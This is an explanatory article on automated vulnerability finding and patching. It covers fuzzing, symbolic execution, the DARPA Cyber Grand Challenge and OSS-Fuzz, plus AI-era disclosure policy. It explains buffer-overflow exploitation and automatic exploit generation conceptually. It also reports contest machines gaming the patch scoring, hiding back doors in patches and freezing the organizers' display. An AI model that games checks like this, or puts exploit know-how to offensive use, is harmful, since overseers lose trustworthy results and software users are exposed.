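# Automated cyber defense as an early test of machine-speed protective AI

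## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited

Automated cyber defense is the use of computer programs to find and repair security flaws in other programs, with little or no human help. In 2013, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited teams to build fully automatic systems for a public contest, with a final in 2016. A second DARPA contest ran from 2023 to 2025 and brought in language models. During 2026, AI developers reported thousands of flaws their models had found in widely used software. Attackers can use the same techniques, so the practical question is whether AI can find and repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, across all the software people depend on.

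A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not intend. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, usually because the software's maintainers do not know about it. A *cyber reasoning system* is a machine that finds, confirms and patches vulnerabilities without human help.

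### How a flaw begins

In an invented but ordinary case, a volunteer writes a small library (code meant for reuse in other programs) that lets devices on an office network announce their names. The volunteer publishes it as open source, and makers of printers, routers and cameras copy it into their products. The library sets aside 64 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a name. Each message starts with one byte that gives the length of the name, and the library copies that many bytes into the buffer without checking whether the length exceeds 64.

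An ordinary device sends a twelve-byte name, which fits in the library's 64-byte buffer. A message with a length of 200 makes the library write 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever else the program keeps there. That can include the return address, which tells the processor where to continue once the current routine ends. An attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can replace this address and take over the program. Modern systems make this harder, for example by randomizing the layout of memory at each start, and a working exploit may need several more techniques. The mistake is one of the oldest in programming, and both people and coding models can make it.

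CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and software makers deal with such flaws, divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Machines now do much of the work in some phases and very little in others.

### Finding and confirming it

The library may carry its flaw for years before anybody looks for it. One way to automate the search is *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. A typical fuzzer starts with a few valid messages, changes bytes at random and runs the library on each result. If an altered message reaches code that no earlier message reached, the fuzzer keeps that message to change further. Before long it changes the length byte. Of a byte's 256 possible values, 191 are larger than 64, so a random change there causes the overflow about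 three times in four.

The overflow may still go unnoticed. A length of 66 overwrites two bytes beyond the buffer, and if the program never uses them again, the run ends normally. Developers therefore fuzz a test version that includes a *sanitizer*, a check that reports hidden errors such as reading or writing outside allotted memory. A common design puts forbidden zones around every buffer and checks whether each memory access touches one. The test version then halts at the 65th byte and prints the line of code responsible. The checks slow the program and use extra memory, so developers usually leave them out of the product they ship.

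Fuzzing works poorly when only a tiny fraction of inputs can reach a flaw. If the library ignores every message that does not open with one particular four-byte code, and the fuzzer has no valid sample to start from, a random guess at the code has a 1 in 2³² chance of success, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. *Symbolic execution* treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that reach a chosen point in the program. In this example, the first four bytes must equal the code and the length must exceed 64, and a solver produces a suitable message almost at once. However, symbolic execution struggles with long programs because the number of possible paths can double at every branch, so forty branches in a row give up to 2⁴⁰ paths, about a trillion. Language models can read the source code, much as a human auditor does, and point to a copy operation that lacks a length check.

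All of this yields suspected flaws, many of them wrong or trivial. A *proof of vulnerability*, an input that reliably triggers a flaw, shows that the flaw is real. For the library, one message with a length of 200 is enough, and anyone can replay it. A machine can produce and replay such a message on its own, but people commonly check the result before it goes any further. Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, which explains a public tally of flaws found by the company's Claude models, defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or hypothesis not yet sorted. Outside security firms then review findings and help notify the people responsible for the software.

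People can take longer to check and report software flaws than an AI takes to find them. In an early case, Claude found a crash in the Firefox browser. One researcher at Anthropic reproduced it on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues checked it again. The team then sent a report to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, with a patch that Claude had written and people had validated. While they did this, Claude found fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla encouraged the team to send everything in bulk, without validating each crash first. Mozilla has its own security staff, and a lone volunteer could hardly make the same offer.

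### From the patch to the printer

The report goes to the *maintainer*, the person responsible for a piece of open-source software. In the example, this is the volunteer who wrote the library. The repair appears to be one line of code that rejects any message whose length exceeds 64.

Even that line may be wrong. C programs usually mark the end of a text with an extra zero byte. If the library adds one after the name, a 64-byte name still puts a 65th byte outside the buffer, and the limit should have been 63. The faulty patch would pass a quick test because it stops the message that came with the report. A limit of 20 would be safe but would break every device with a longer name. A *semantically correct patch* removes the cause of the flaw and keeps the program's intended behavior, which passing the available tests does not guarantee. Human repairs do not always meet this standard either.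 *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully.

Models can now draft such patches in large numbers. Under its policy *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its report when it has one, labels where the patch came from, and offers to work with the maintainer on a version fit for release. The maintainer usually makes the final decision, with good reason, since they know what the software is supposed to do and will have to maintain the change.

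Once the maintainer accepts the patch and releases a new version, the flaw often receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The printers are still vulnerable. Programmers call the volunteer's project *upstream*, meaning the original from which other products copy their code and fixes. Every manufacturer downstream has to notice the new release, carry the fix over into its own copy, which it may have modified, test the result and ship an update. Large vendors have standing procedures for this. In *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings*, Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux assembled from many open-source projects, describes the four stages of its procedure: discovery, triage, remediation and disclosure. A small camera maker may have no procedure, or may not know that its product contains the library.

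The last step is installing the fix, and the work this takes varies more than at any other step. A browser updates itself overnight, while an administrator in a hospital or factory may first have to test the update and find an hour when the machines can stop. Someone also has to remember that devices such as printers run software that needs updating.

### Disclosure and the window of exposure

Anyone who finds a flaw in other people's software holds dangerous information. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a paper on flaw reporting under a European Union law, traces how customs for handling that information have changed. Under direct disclosure, the finder and vendor negotiate in private, and others may never learn of the flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw, perhaps without warning the vendor. Both practices survive, but the norm today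 is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed period, often 90 days. The private stage gives the vendor a head start on attackers, while the deadline keeps the vendor from ignoring the report indefinitely.

AI developers have begun to adapt these rules to the volume of flaws they expect. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a policy for reporting flaws in other parties' software, on the ground that AI systems are becoming more capable in this area. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic is shortening its 90-day deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a target of 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. In ordinary cases, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for two more weeks. If a maintainer has not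 answered after 15 days, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

Shorter deadlines make sense if other people's models can find the same flaw, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But they are hardest on volunteers who already have a backlog of reports. To ease that burden, Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports, though it makes no such allowance for flaws under active attack. Before it discloses a finding, the company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that does not reveal the details. When the full record is published later, anyone can compute its fingerprint and check that Anthropic has not altered the record since publishing the original fingerprint.

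The *window of exposure* is the period in which attackers can use a flaw on a machine that has not yet received the fix. William Arbaugh, William Fithen and John McHugh wrote about such "windows of vulnerability" in a 2000 case study. Recent work on the timing of attacks, such as *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), still cites it. The window can open long before a patch exists. In research that *SoK* cites, zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public.

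For flaws that no attacker knew about, the patch itself may be what first exposes users to attack. Anyone can compare the old version of the library with the new one. The only difference is a line that rejects lengths above 63, which shows which part of the message matters and what value breaks the older version. An attacker can then set the length to 200 and look for devices that have not updated. Where the source code is secret, the same comparison works on the machine code, with more effort. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to update. That delay hinders attackers who need an explanation, but it does much less against those who can work out the flaw from the patch. Anyone can read an open-source patch, including with the help of a capable language model.

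### Three meanings of "faster than attackers"

Claims that AI defenders are faster than attackers can mean that, before attackers can use a flaw, defenders have found it, released a patch, or had the patch installed on every machine that runs the software. Each step depends on the one before it, so if the patch is installed everywhere in time, the flaw must also have been found and the patch released in time. Defenders who find a flaw in time may still release the patch too late, or release it in time but not have it installed everywhere before attackers can use the flaw.

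A machine's window of exposure is *I* − *A*, whenever that number is positive. Now suppose no attacker knew of the flaw until the patch came out. Then *A* equals *P* plus the *time to exploit*, the time between publication of a flaw or its patch and the first known attack that uses it. Likewise *I* equals *P* plus the *time to install*, the time between release of a patch and its installation on the machines that need it. Subtract one from the other and *P* drops out:

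window of exposure = time to install − time to exploit

If attackers need 5 days to exploit a flaw after its patch is released, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the patch, the hospital is exposed for 25 days. This is true whether the maintainer took two hours or two months to write the patch. Finding such a flaw and writing its patch sooner only makes the 25 days start earlier.

Quick repair helps with flaws that attackers already know about or would soon have found, because an earlier patch ends attacks sooner or prevents them. But patching a flaw that no attacker would ever have found creates a danger where there was none in practice. Defenders who search for flaws on a large scale are therefore counting on rediscovery, meaning that attackers would find the same flaws before long. Rediscovery becomes more likely as search tools become cheaper and more widely available.

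By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the rest were recent reports, and the company may not hear of every fix, but flaws are clearly being found faster than they are fixed. *SoK* reports that disclosures across the public record more than doubled in 2026, while the time to fix a flaw and the time to attack it showed no noticeable change. For users, the most important question is whether patches are installed as quickly as flaws are exploited, which has to be measured separately.

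### Why people treat software as a test of protective AI

The idea of using machines to protect people from other machines is older than any of these systems. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular nanotechnology, proposed "active shields" in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He feared tiny machines that copy themselves and spread too fast for people to respond, so he wanted defensive machines in place beforehand. They would work somewhat like white blood cells, with built-in limits to keep their owners from using them for attack. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, has since developed the proposal. Its chapter *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* describes an active shield as a deployed network of systems that detect and respond to attacks. The chapter also says that such a shield could turn out to be a permanent military takeover, and proposes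 many separate shields that monitor one another.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued more broadly that some technologies make attack easier and others make defense easier, and that people should deliberately speed up the defensive ones rather than slow everything down or trust a small group with great power. He called the program "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. Cyber defense was one of its main fields. Buterin distinguished it from defense against misinformation because, in cyber defense, reasonable people can readily agree who the attacker is. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), again lists cyber defense among the pillars, beside biological, physical and information defense.

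Software lets researchers try these ideas out now, for three reasons. First, feedback is fast. Replaying the 200-byte message against a patched library takes a fraction of a second, whereas a vaccine trial takes months. Second, results are measurable, because the message either triggers the flaw or does not, and public records give dates for many reports, fixes and attacks. Scoring whether a patch preserves everything the program should do is harder. Third, the adversaries are real. Criminals and intelligence services have money and secrets to gain, and they change their methods when a defense works. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, describes organizations that are already weighing major changes to how they repair and report flaws, because attackers with AI tools may soon find them at "machine speed". Some of these advantages are specific to software, where a finished repair costs almost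 nothing to copy, and this limits how far any result applies to threats such as engineered pathogens.

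## The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2013 to 2016

In 2013 the parts of an automatic defender already existed separately. Researchers had fuzzers, symbolic execution engines and programs that turned some crashes into exploits, but people still chose which tool to run, interpreted the output and wrote the repair. DARPA wanted to find out whether a machine could do the whole job alone. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by the people who designed the scoring, quotes the official aim, which was to combine the speed and scale of automation with reasoning better than that of human experts. Mike Walker, the DARPA manager who launched the contest, modeled it on capture the flag, a game in which teams of hackers defend their own copies of some programs while attacking everybody else's. In DARPA's version, people would build machines that then played without human help.

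### A purpose-built arena

DARPA first made the problem smaller. Programs rely on the operating system for services such as sending data or reserving memory, and Linux offers more than 300 of these "system calls". A symbolic execution engine needs a hand-written model of each one. DARPA therefore created DECREE, an operating system with seven system calls and no stored files. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the Santa Barbara group that came third, reports that many members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible. GrammaTech, a company behind the second-placed system, adds in *The Cyber Grand Challenge* that DECREE also made the contest safer, because machines built for it would have been useless had they escaped onto the internet.

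In another respect the task was harder than much everyday security work, because the contestants received only compiled programs, the numerical instructions that a processor runs. Compiling discards most of what helps a human reader, such as variable names and the declared sizes of buffers.

More than 100 teams registered. In the qualifier on June 3, 2015, each machine had 24 hours to work on 131 unfamiliar programs, each with at least one deliberate flaw. A machine earned points for a patched replacement, and twice as many if it also supplied an input that crashed the original. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which then ran the human capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, counted 28 participating teams, which together found flaws in more than 99 of the programs.

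Finding flaws did not guarantee a place among the seven finalists. *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company's machine found flaws in 65 programs, patched 94 and still came ninth. DARPA kept its tools for measuring speed secret to prevent teams from tuning their machines to them. The company's own tests suggested that its slowest patching method added 33% to processor time, but the official figure was 76%. By its own measurements, the company would have come second.

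The final took place in a Las Vegas ballroom on August 4, 2016. DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores. An air gap separated the machines from outside networks, and a robotic arm carried discs of game data across it. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) gives the playing time as almost ten hours, but the start and end times in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, give 9 hours and 12 minutes, divided into 96 rounds.

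Over those rounds the organizers introduced and retired 82 new programs, usually with 15 in play at once. A successful attack now required more than a crash. The attacker had to either steer the processor to an address chosen by the referee, with a chosen value in one of its registers, or read four bytes from a secret page of memory. The organizers gave every patched program to all the rivals, who could look for flaws the patch had missed.

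### From a crash to an exploit

The eventual winner, Mayhem, began as research at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues) presented a system that worked on compiled programs and backed every bug it reported with a working exploit. Some of the researchers founded a company, ForAllSecure, which entered the contest. Team Shellphish published the code of its system, Mechanical Phish, so its inner workings are the best documented. The finalists' methods had much in common.

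All seven finalists began with fuzzing, and according to Team Shellphish they all used the same free fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, which works like the one in the printer library example. The finalists could also feed it recorded traffic between the contest's programs and their simulated users, which exercised much of each program. Some recordings failed on replay because the program issued a new random login code and required it back, but the recording contained the old one. GrammaTech's team programmed its machine, Xandra, to look for text in the recording that the program had sent and the user had repeated, and to replace it with the new code.

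Fuzzing alone stalled on some programs. John Berry, who wrote one of the contest's programs, describes a game in which the player can overflow a 32-byte buffer by renaming a monster. The overflow is of the simplest kind, but a machine has to cross the game's map to reach the monster. Random moves might get there on a small map but would probably fail on a large one.

Mechanical Phish dealt with such obstacles through a tool called Driller, which ran symbolic execution only along paths that the fuzzer had already found:

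1. The fuzzer passes on an input that reached new code, such as a message that the program read and then rejected for lacking the right password.
2. The symbolic engine follows the same path through the program and records the condition at every branch. It holds each byte at the value the fuzzer used, so it has little to solve along the way.
3. At a branch whose other side the fuzzer has never reached, the engine releases the bytes and asks a solver for values that lead there. If the branch compares the input with a password, the solution contains the password.
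4. The new input goes back to the fuzzer, which explores the code beyond the branch at full speed.

This division of labor keeps the number of paths manageable. Mayhem used a similar loop. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018), who heads ForAllSecure, reports that fuzzing found 67% of the bugs Mayhem uncovered and symbolic execution found 33%. He warns that these figures understate the contribution of symbolic execution, the slower method, because the fuzzer often found a bug only after symbolic execution had taken it to the right part of the program.

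The machine then had to turn a crash into an exploit. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, illustrate this with a tiny program that reads a name into a 20-byte buffer and prints a greeting. A 24-byte name fills the buffer and overwrites the four-byte return address after it. Mechanical Phish replays the crash symbolically and finds that bytes 21 to 24 of the input control where the processor goes next. It adds two constraints to its equations: the first 20 bytes must contain the attacker's own short program, and the last four must contain that program's address. A solver then produces the exploit, which is an input that meets both constraints.

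Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 of the final's programs but produced exploits for only 15, still the most of any finalist. Part of the shortfall came from programming errors, including a stray line that disabled attacks on every program made of several parts. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also point to a more fundamental limit. A human attacker often prepares the program's memory through a series of harmless steps before triggering the flaw, while Mechanical Phish depended on the fuzzer happening to find a crash with everything already in place.

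### Patching without source code

Changing a compiled program can easily break it, because its instructions refer to one another by position and inserting a few bytes shifts everything after them. Mechanical Phish had two ways to handle this. It could overwrite an instruction with a jump to new code elsewhere, which then jumped back. This was reliable but made the program slower. It could also convert the whole program back into a readable list of instructions, edit the list and rebuild the program. Programs rebuilt this way ran faster but broke more often.

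Most of the protections Mechanical Phish inserted did not require locating the flaw. One technique scrambled each return address with a random number when a routine began and unscrambled it just before the routine returned. If an overflow had replaced the address in the meantime, unscrambling garbled the attacker's value, and the program crashed instead of jumping to the address the attacker had chosen. The technique did not fix the overflow. Mayhem combined general hardening with checks placed at the bugs it had found, then compared the candidate patches on tests it had generated. Shellphish had also planned repairs for specific bugs but lacked the people to finish them.

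Hardening is not a semantically correct patch, because it leaves the cause of the flaw in place. The organizers had tried to discourage it by penalizing patches that made a program slower or larger. But the contest's programs were so small that the organizers had padded them with an unused document and some pointless arithmetic to make measurement possible. Price and colleagues compared the replacement programs with the originals and found that teams had learned to remove this padding to offset the time and space that hardening added. The qualifier had rewarded even cruder tricks. Team Shellphish found that at least one qualifying team had replaced any instruction that crashed with an orderly exit.

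Teams also built traps into their patches. One planted a flaw that was easy to find in a laboratory copy but unreachable on the contest machines, so that rivals wasted attacks on it. Several hid back doors in their patched programs in case a rival copied them. Mechanical Phish added code that froze a common analysis tool and also froze the organizers' live display. Shellphish considered rivals' patched programs too dangerous for its heavier analysis and knew of no team that risked it. Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced, but this is weak evidence of the patches' quality because they received so little scrutiny.

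### When a patch costs more than the flaw

In every round, each machine received a score for each program in play:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

*Availability* ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program failed its tests or used more than 5% extra time or memory. *Security* was 2 if no rival successfully attacked the program in that round and 1 if any did. *Evaluation*, which rewarded attack, was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine exploited. Installing a patch took the program out of service for one round, so its availability for that round was zero.

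Suppose a machine has no exploit for a program, so that evaluation is 1. It can then score as follows in a single round:

| Situation | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Original program, no successful attack | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 | 200 |
| Original program, successful attack | 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 100 |
| Round in which the patch goes in | 100 × 0 × 2 × 1 | 0 |
| Secure patch that cuts availability to 0.9 | 100 × 0.9 × 2 × 1 | 180 |
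| Secure patch that cuts availability to 0.5 | 100 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 | 100 |

A team loses 100 points when a rival successfully attacks its program, and 200 when it takes the program down for a round in which nobody would have attacked. A patch that halves availability scores no better afterwards than a program that rivals exploit in every round. Over ten rounds, a patch with an availability of 0.9 loses one round to downtime and earns 180 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 1,620. The untouched program earns 2,000 if nobody breaks in and 1,700 if rivals succeed in three rounds, so the patch scores higher only if they would have succeeded in four or more.

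Whether to patch therefore depended on how many programs rivals would exploit. Shellphish guessed about 70% and had Mechanical Phish patch nearly every program once. The finalists exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%, although every program had a flaw that its author had shown to be exploitable. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) gives the figure as 20 of 82 in its introduction but mistakenly as 20 of 87 a page later. Price and colleagues also report 20 of 82, and GrammaTech confirms the total of 82, counting 213 programs of which 131 were for the qualifier and 82 for the final.

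Mechanical Phish generated patches for 78 of the 82 programs. It later withdrew 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they made it too slow. It lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone. In round 39 it patched one program, and the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped as well, because measuring one service could disturb the measurements of another. In response, it withdrew every patch, which caused more downtime. Its score fell from 2,792 in that round to 1,048 in the next.

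### Would doing nothing have won?

Mayhem built an early lead and then stopped working properly. In Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a ForAllSecure podcast, team members recall noticing that it was no longer sending traffic, although they had designed it to send something every round. They asked to reboot it. DARPA checked its own equipment, found no fault there and refused, because a machine that needed rescuing was not autonomous. The team never established the cause. Its best guess is that data arrived faster than Mayhem could process it, so Mayhem was submitting answers for rounds that were already over. Computerworld reported that Mayhem was disabled for most of the last 30 rounds, and Team Shellphish dates Mayhem's last successful attack even earlier, to round 49. Mayhem still won the $2 million prize.

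In *the only winning move*, an analyst who writes as fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's published round-by-round data to calculate what a machine that did nothing would have scored. The calculation assumes that any attack that worked on at least one finalist would also have worked on the idle machine. The result was 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Team Shellphish used the harsher assumption that a program once exploited stays exploited, and estimated 255,678 points, also enough for third place.

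The table shows that result alongside the official scores and Team Shellphish's count of exploited programs. The last column comes from *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), a talk by a member of the Xandra team who calculated how many points each machine gained or lost by defending itself.

| Machine | Points | Programs it exploited | Programs on which rivals exploited it | Net result of defending |
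|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 | +1,630 |
| *Doing nothing (simulated)* | *258,500* | *0* | – | *0* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 | −24,690 |

A machine that did nothing would have outscored five of the seven finalists, including the one that exploited the most programs and lost the fewest, but it would not have won. The round-by-round scores show that Mayhem's victory came from the first 30 rounds, when it earned about 11,700 points more than an idle machine would have. After that, it earned almost exactly what an idle machine would have, and the two scores are identical in 24 of the last 25 rounds. Xandra, which kept working, gained only about 1,700 points on Mayhem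 over the last 30 rounds and finished 8,006 behind. Mayhem therefore won through early attacks and a few well-chosen patches, and its later breakdown lost it few points because few rivals were attacking successfully.

In hindsight, the best strategy was to patch selectively. Team Shellphish calculated that its machine would have scored 267,065 if it had made the same attacks but never patched. If it had patched programs only after attacking them with its own exploits, it would have scored 271,506, narrowly beating Mayhem. Having an exploit was a fair sign that rivals had one too or soon would. Mayhem followed a similar rule, treating any bug it found within seconds as one its rivals would also find.

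Patching every program would have made sense only if the patches blocked attacks with little loss of availability. In fuzyll's data, a rival broke into at least one machine's copy of a program in about 260 of the 1,422 program-rounds (one program in play for one round). An idle machine would have lost roughly 26,000 points to those attacks, while a machine that patched all 82 programs once would have lost 16,400 points to downtime. Perfect patches, installed before any attack, would therefore have left a machine nearly 10,000 points ahead of an idle one, but an average availability loss of about 3.5% would have wiped out that gain. Even before any machine had patched anything, measured availability differed by up to 1.6 percentage points between finalists running identical programs.

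These simulations have weaknesses. As fuzyll acknowledges, some attacks may have failed only because every finalist had patched, and would have worked on an idle machine. Team Shellphish thinks this was rare, since Mayhem patched only ten programs. More important, the value of doing nothing depends on what the other competitors do. The idle machine would have lost far more if Mayhem had kept attacking for the whole final, or if the finalists had exploited 70% of the programs.

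The rules also contributed to the success of inaction. In the qualifier, the organizers tested every patch against the known attack for each planted flaw, and a machine that returned the original program scored zero. In the final they dropped these reference attacks, expecting them to fail against programs that had already changed, so an unpatched flaw hurt a machine's score only if a rival exploited it. Price and colleagues concede that reference attacks might have encouraged defense. A planted flaw in the final had to go unexploited only until the organizers retired the program, after about 100 minutes on average. Real software can stay in use for years and has far more than six possible attackers, so the success of inaction in Las Vegas does not justify leaving real flaws unpatched. The harm from a bad patch does carry over to real software, since an owner whose system breaks after an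 update has a reason to delay the next one.

### Mayhem against human teams

The next day Mayhem entered the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest against 14 human teams. The organizers had adopted the machines' format so that Mayhem could take part. In the announcement of the Grand Challenge's final results (DARPA, 2016), Walker said that any finish above last place would be shocking. Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). The team above it had 73,368, and the winner, a team with close ties to Carnegie Mellon and ForAllSecure, had 113,555.

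The gap at the bottom was small, and Brumley notes that Mayhem was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. But if the scoring followed that of the machine final, a passive player would also have collected many points, and the narrow gap makes Mayhem look better than it was. According to Brumley, people were better at guessing which parts of a program were suspicious and could invent kinds of attack that nobody had programmed into a machine, while Mayhem was more exact. At one point the winning team suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem solved the complicated conditions around that line in a fraction of a second.

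Shellphish had a human team in the same contest and let Mechanical Phish play alongside it. When its human teammates explored a program, the machine used the inputs they typed as starting points for its own search. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues credit the machine with more than half the vulnerabilities the combined team found. In *Rise of the HaCRS*, members of the group and others then tested whether such help required experts. They asked people with no security training to interact with contest programs and gave the resulting inputs to the machine. With those inputs, the number of bugs found in 85 programs rose from 36 to 56. The untrained helpers could tell what a program was for, which the machine could not work out.

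### Limits of the closed setting

Walker called the final "clear proof of principle" that machine-speed cyber defense was possible, which is fair for the closed setting. Over nine hours, seven machines worked on programs they had never seen, and between them found flaws, proved them, patched programs and decided when to do each. Nobody stepped in, even when Mayhem failed. An organizer quoted in Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Win Attests to Benefits of Automated Security in DARPA Competition* (2016) described a machine that analyzed an unfamiliar program, found it vulnerable and patched it within five minutes. The machines also found and blocked a flaw that the organizers had not planted. Davidson lists three famous flaws from real software, rebuilt for DECREE, that machines patched in under five minutes. One was Heartbleed, which had gone unnoticed on real servers for more than two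 years.

That comparison favors the machines, because they received small programs that were all guaranteed to be vulnerable, while the people who found the real Heartbleed had no such guarantee about the code they were reading. Mayhem had already searched real software, however. Brumley reports a study of 37,391 Linux programs in which it found 13,875 new bugs, 250 of which gave an attacker control of a command line. The repair techniques were further from practical use. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues did not expect their method of rebuilding compiled programs to work well on large ones, because it might not distinguish code from data correctly. They compared the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert and whose cars would have done badly in a city.

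The contest also had no real users. It judged whether a patched program still worked by running test cases that the program's author had supplied. Few real programs have such complete tests, and people come to rely on behavior that no test covers. Each machine ran the programs it repaired, so it did not need anyone else to accept its patches. The rules put each patch into service two rounds after submission, or in little more than ten minutes, so the final could not measure the delay that leaves most real machines exposed after a patch comes out.

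## Continuous testing and slow patching, 2016 to 2024

None of the seven finalists came into general use in the form that competed in Las Vegas. ForAllSecure developed Mayhem into a commercial testing product and Shellphish gave its code away, but the contest's small programs and simplified operating system had made the task easier than it is with ordinary software. Most developers also have their own source code, so they have little use for a machine that rewrites compiled programs, as the contest required.

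The part that spread was fuzzing. People still had to show the fuzzer where to start and repair what it found.

### Untrained helpers for a stuck machine

When Mechanical Phish had no recorded traffic to learn from, it started its fuzzer from a single input, the word "fuzz". Symbolic execution got it past password checks but failed on some ordinary code. For example, a program might read the text "7", convert it to a number, and later do something special if the number exceeds 100. The symbolic engine has followed a path on which the input was one digit long, so the solver finds no answer, even though a longer input such as "150" would meet the condition.

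Shoshitaishvili and colleagues designed their 2017 system, HaCRS ("human-assisted cyber reasoning system"), to fill such gaps with help from untrained people. Mechanical Phish directed the search and sent small tasks to people online. Each task gave a worker a short description of a program, a log of earlier sessions and a terminal for trying to make the program do something new. The system listed messages in the program that no input had yet produced, suggested words the program seemed to recognize, and scored each attempt by the new code it reached. The fuzzer then mutated the workers' inputs, and other workers could build on them.

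Just over 300 workers took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, at a cost of about $2,000. On their own they crashed none of the 85 programs, and fuzzing alone crashed 28. Fuzzing with symbolic execution crashed 36, and fuzzing with human help crashed 48. All three together crashed 56, about 55% more than the 36 crashed without human help. One program took pizza orders and expected the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. The automatic tools reached 19% of its code and the workers 52%.

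The researchers still used only contest programs, choosing those that came with descriptions from their authors and that people could operate by typing text. Few online workers could do the same for an encryption library. Such a library's developers already know what it is for, and the service that did spread relied on them.

### Testing open source around the clock

Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, on December 1, 2016, less than four months after the DARPA final. The service did not grow out of the contest. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes several years of earlier work with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, an industry program that supported essential open-source software.

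A project qualifies under Google's *Accepting New Projects* if it has many users or matters to the world's computing infrastructure. Applicants submit a short file with the project's homepage, code repository, main programming language and the email address of an established contributor, who will receive the reports.

Somebody then has to write a *harness*, which Google calls a fuzz target. This is a small piece of code that passes the bytes the fuzzer produces to the part of the software under test. The fuzzer can find flaws only in code that a harness reaches. For the printer library, the harness would pass the bytes to the routine that reads incoming names, as though they had arrived over the network. A harness may be only a few lines long, but its author has to know which routine handles untrusted data and what must happen before the program can call it.

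The rest is largely automatic, as Google's *Architecture* explains. The service regularly fetches the latest code, builds it with the harness and sanitizers, and runs the result on many machines. When an input causes a crash, the service files a private report and notifies the project. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) says the report gives the type of crash and the range of code changes in which it first appeared. The service keeps the crashing input, replays it on later versions, and closes the report once the crash no longer occurs.

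That replay checks only one input. In the printer library, the faulty limit of 64 would stop the 200-byte message, and the service would close the report. But unlike a single test before release, the fuzzer keeps running, so it has a good chance of later trying a length of exactly 64 and filing a new report.

After five months, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. By May 2025, according to its project page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. No other automated system of the period had a comparable public record on software in actual use.

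### Two days to fix, most of a year to find

Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, examined 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports. Once the service detected a bug, developers fixed it in a median of 2 days. But the median bug had a lifespan of 324 days, nearly all of it before anybody knew about the bug. Earlier detection would therefore have shortened these lifespans much more than even instant repair.

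The 324-day figure is an estimate. The researchers identified who made the original mistake for only 8,099 reports, using a tool that works backwards from the repaired lines to the change that probably introduced the error. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, had used the service's own records for 23,907 bugs and found much faster detection, with a median of about 5 days.

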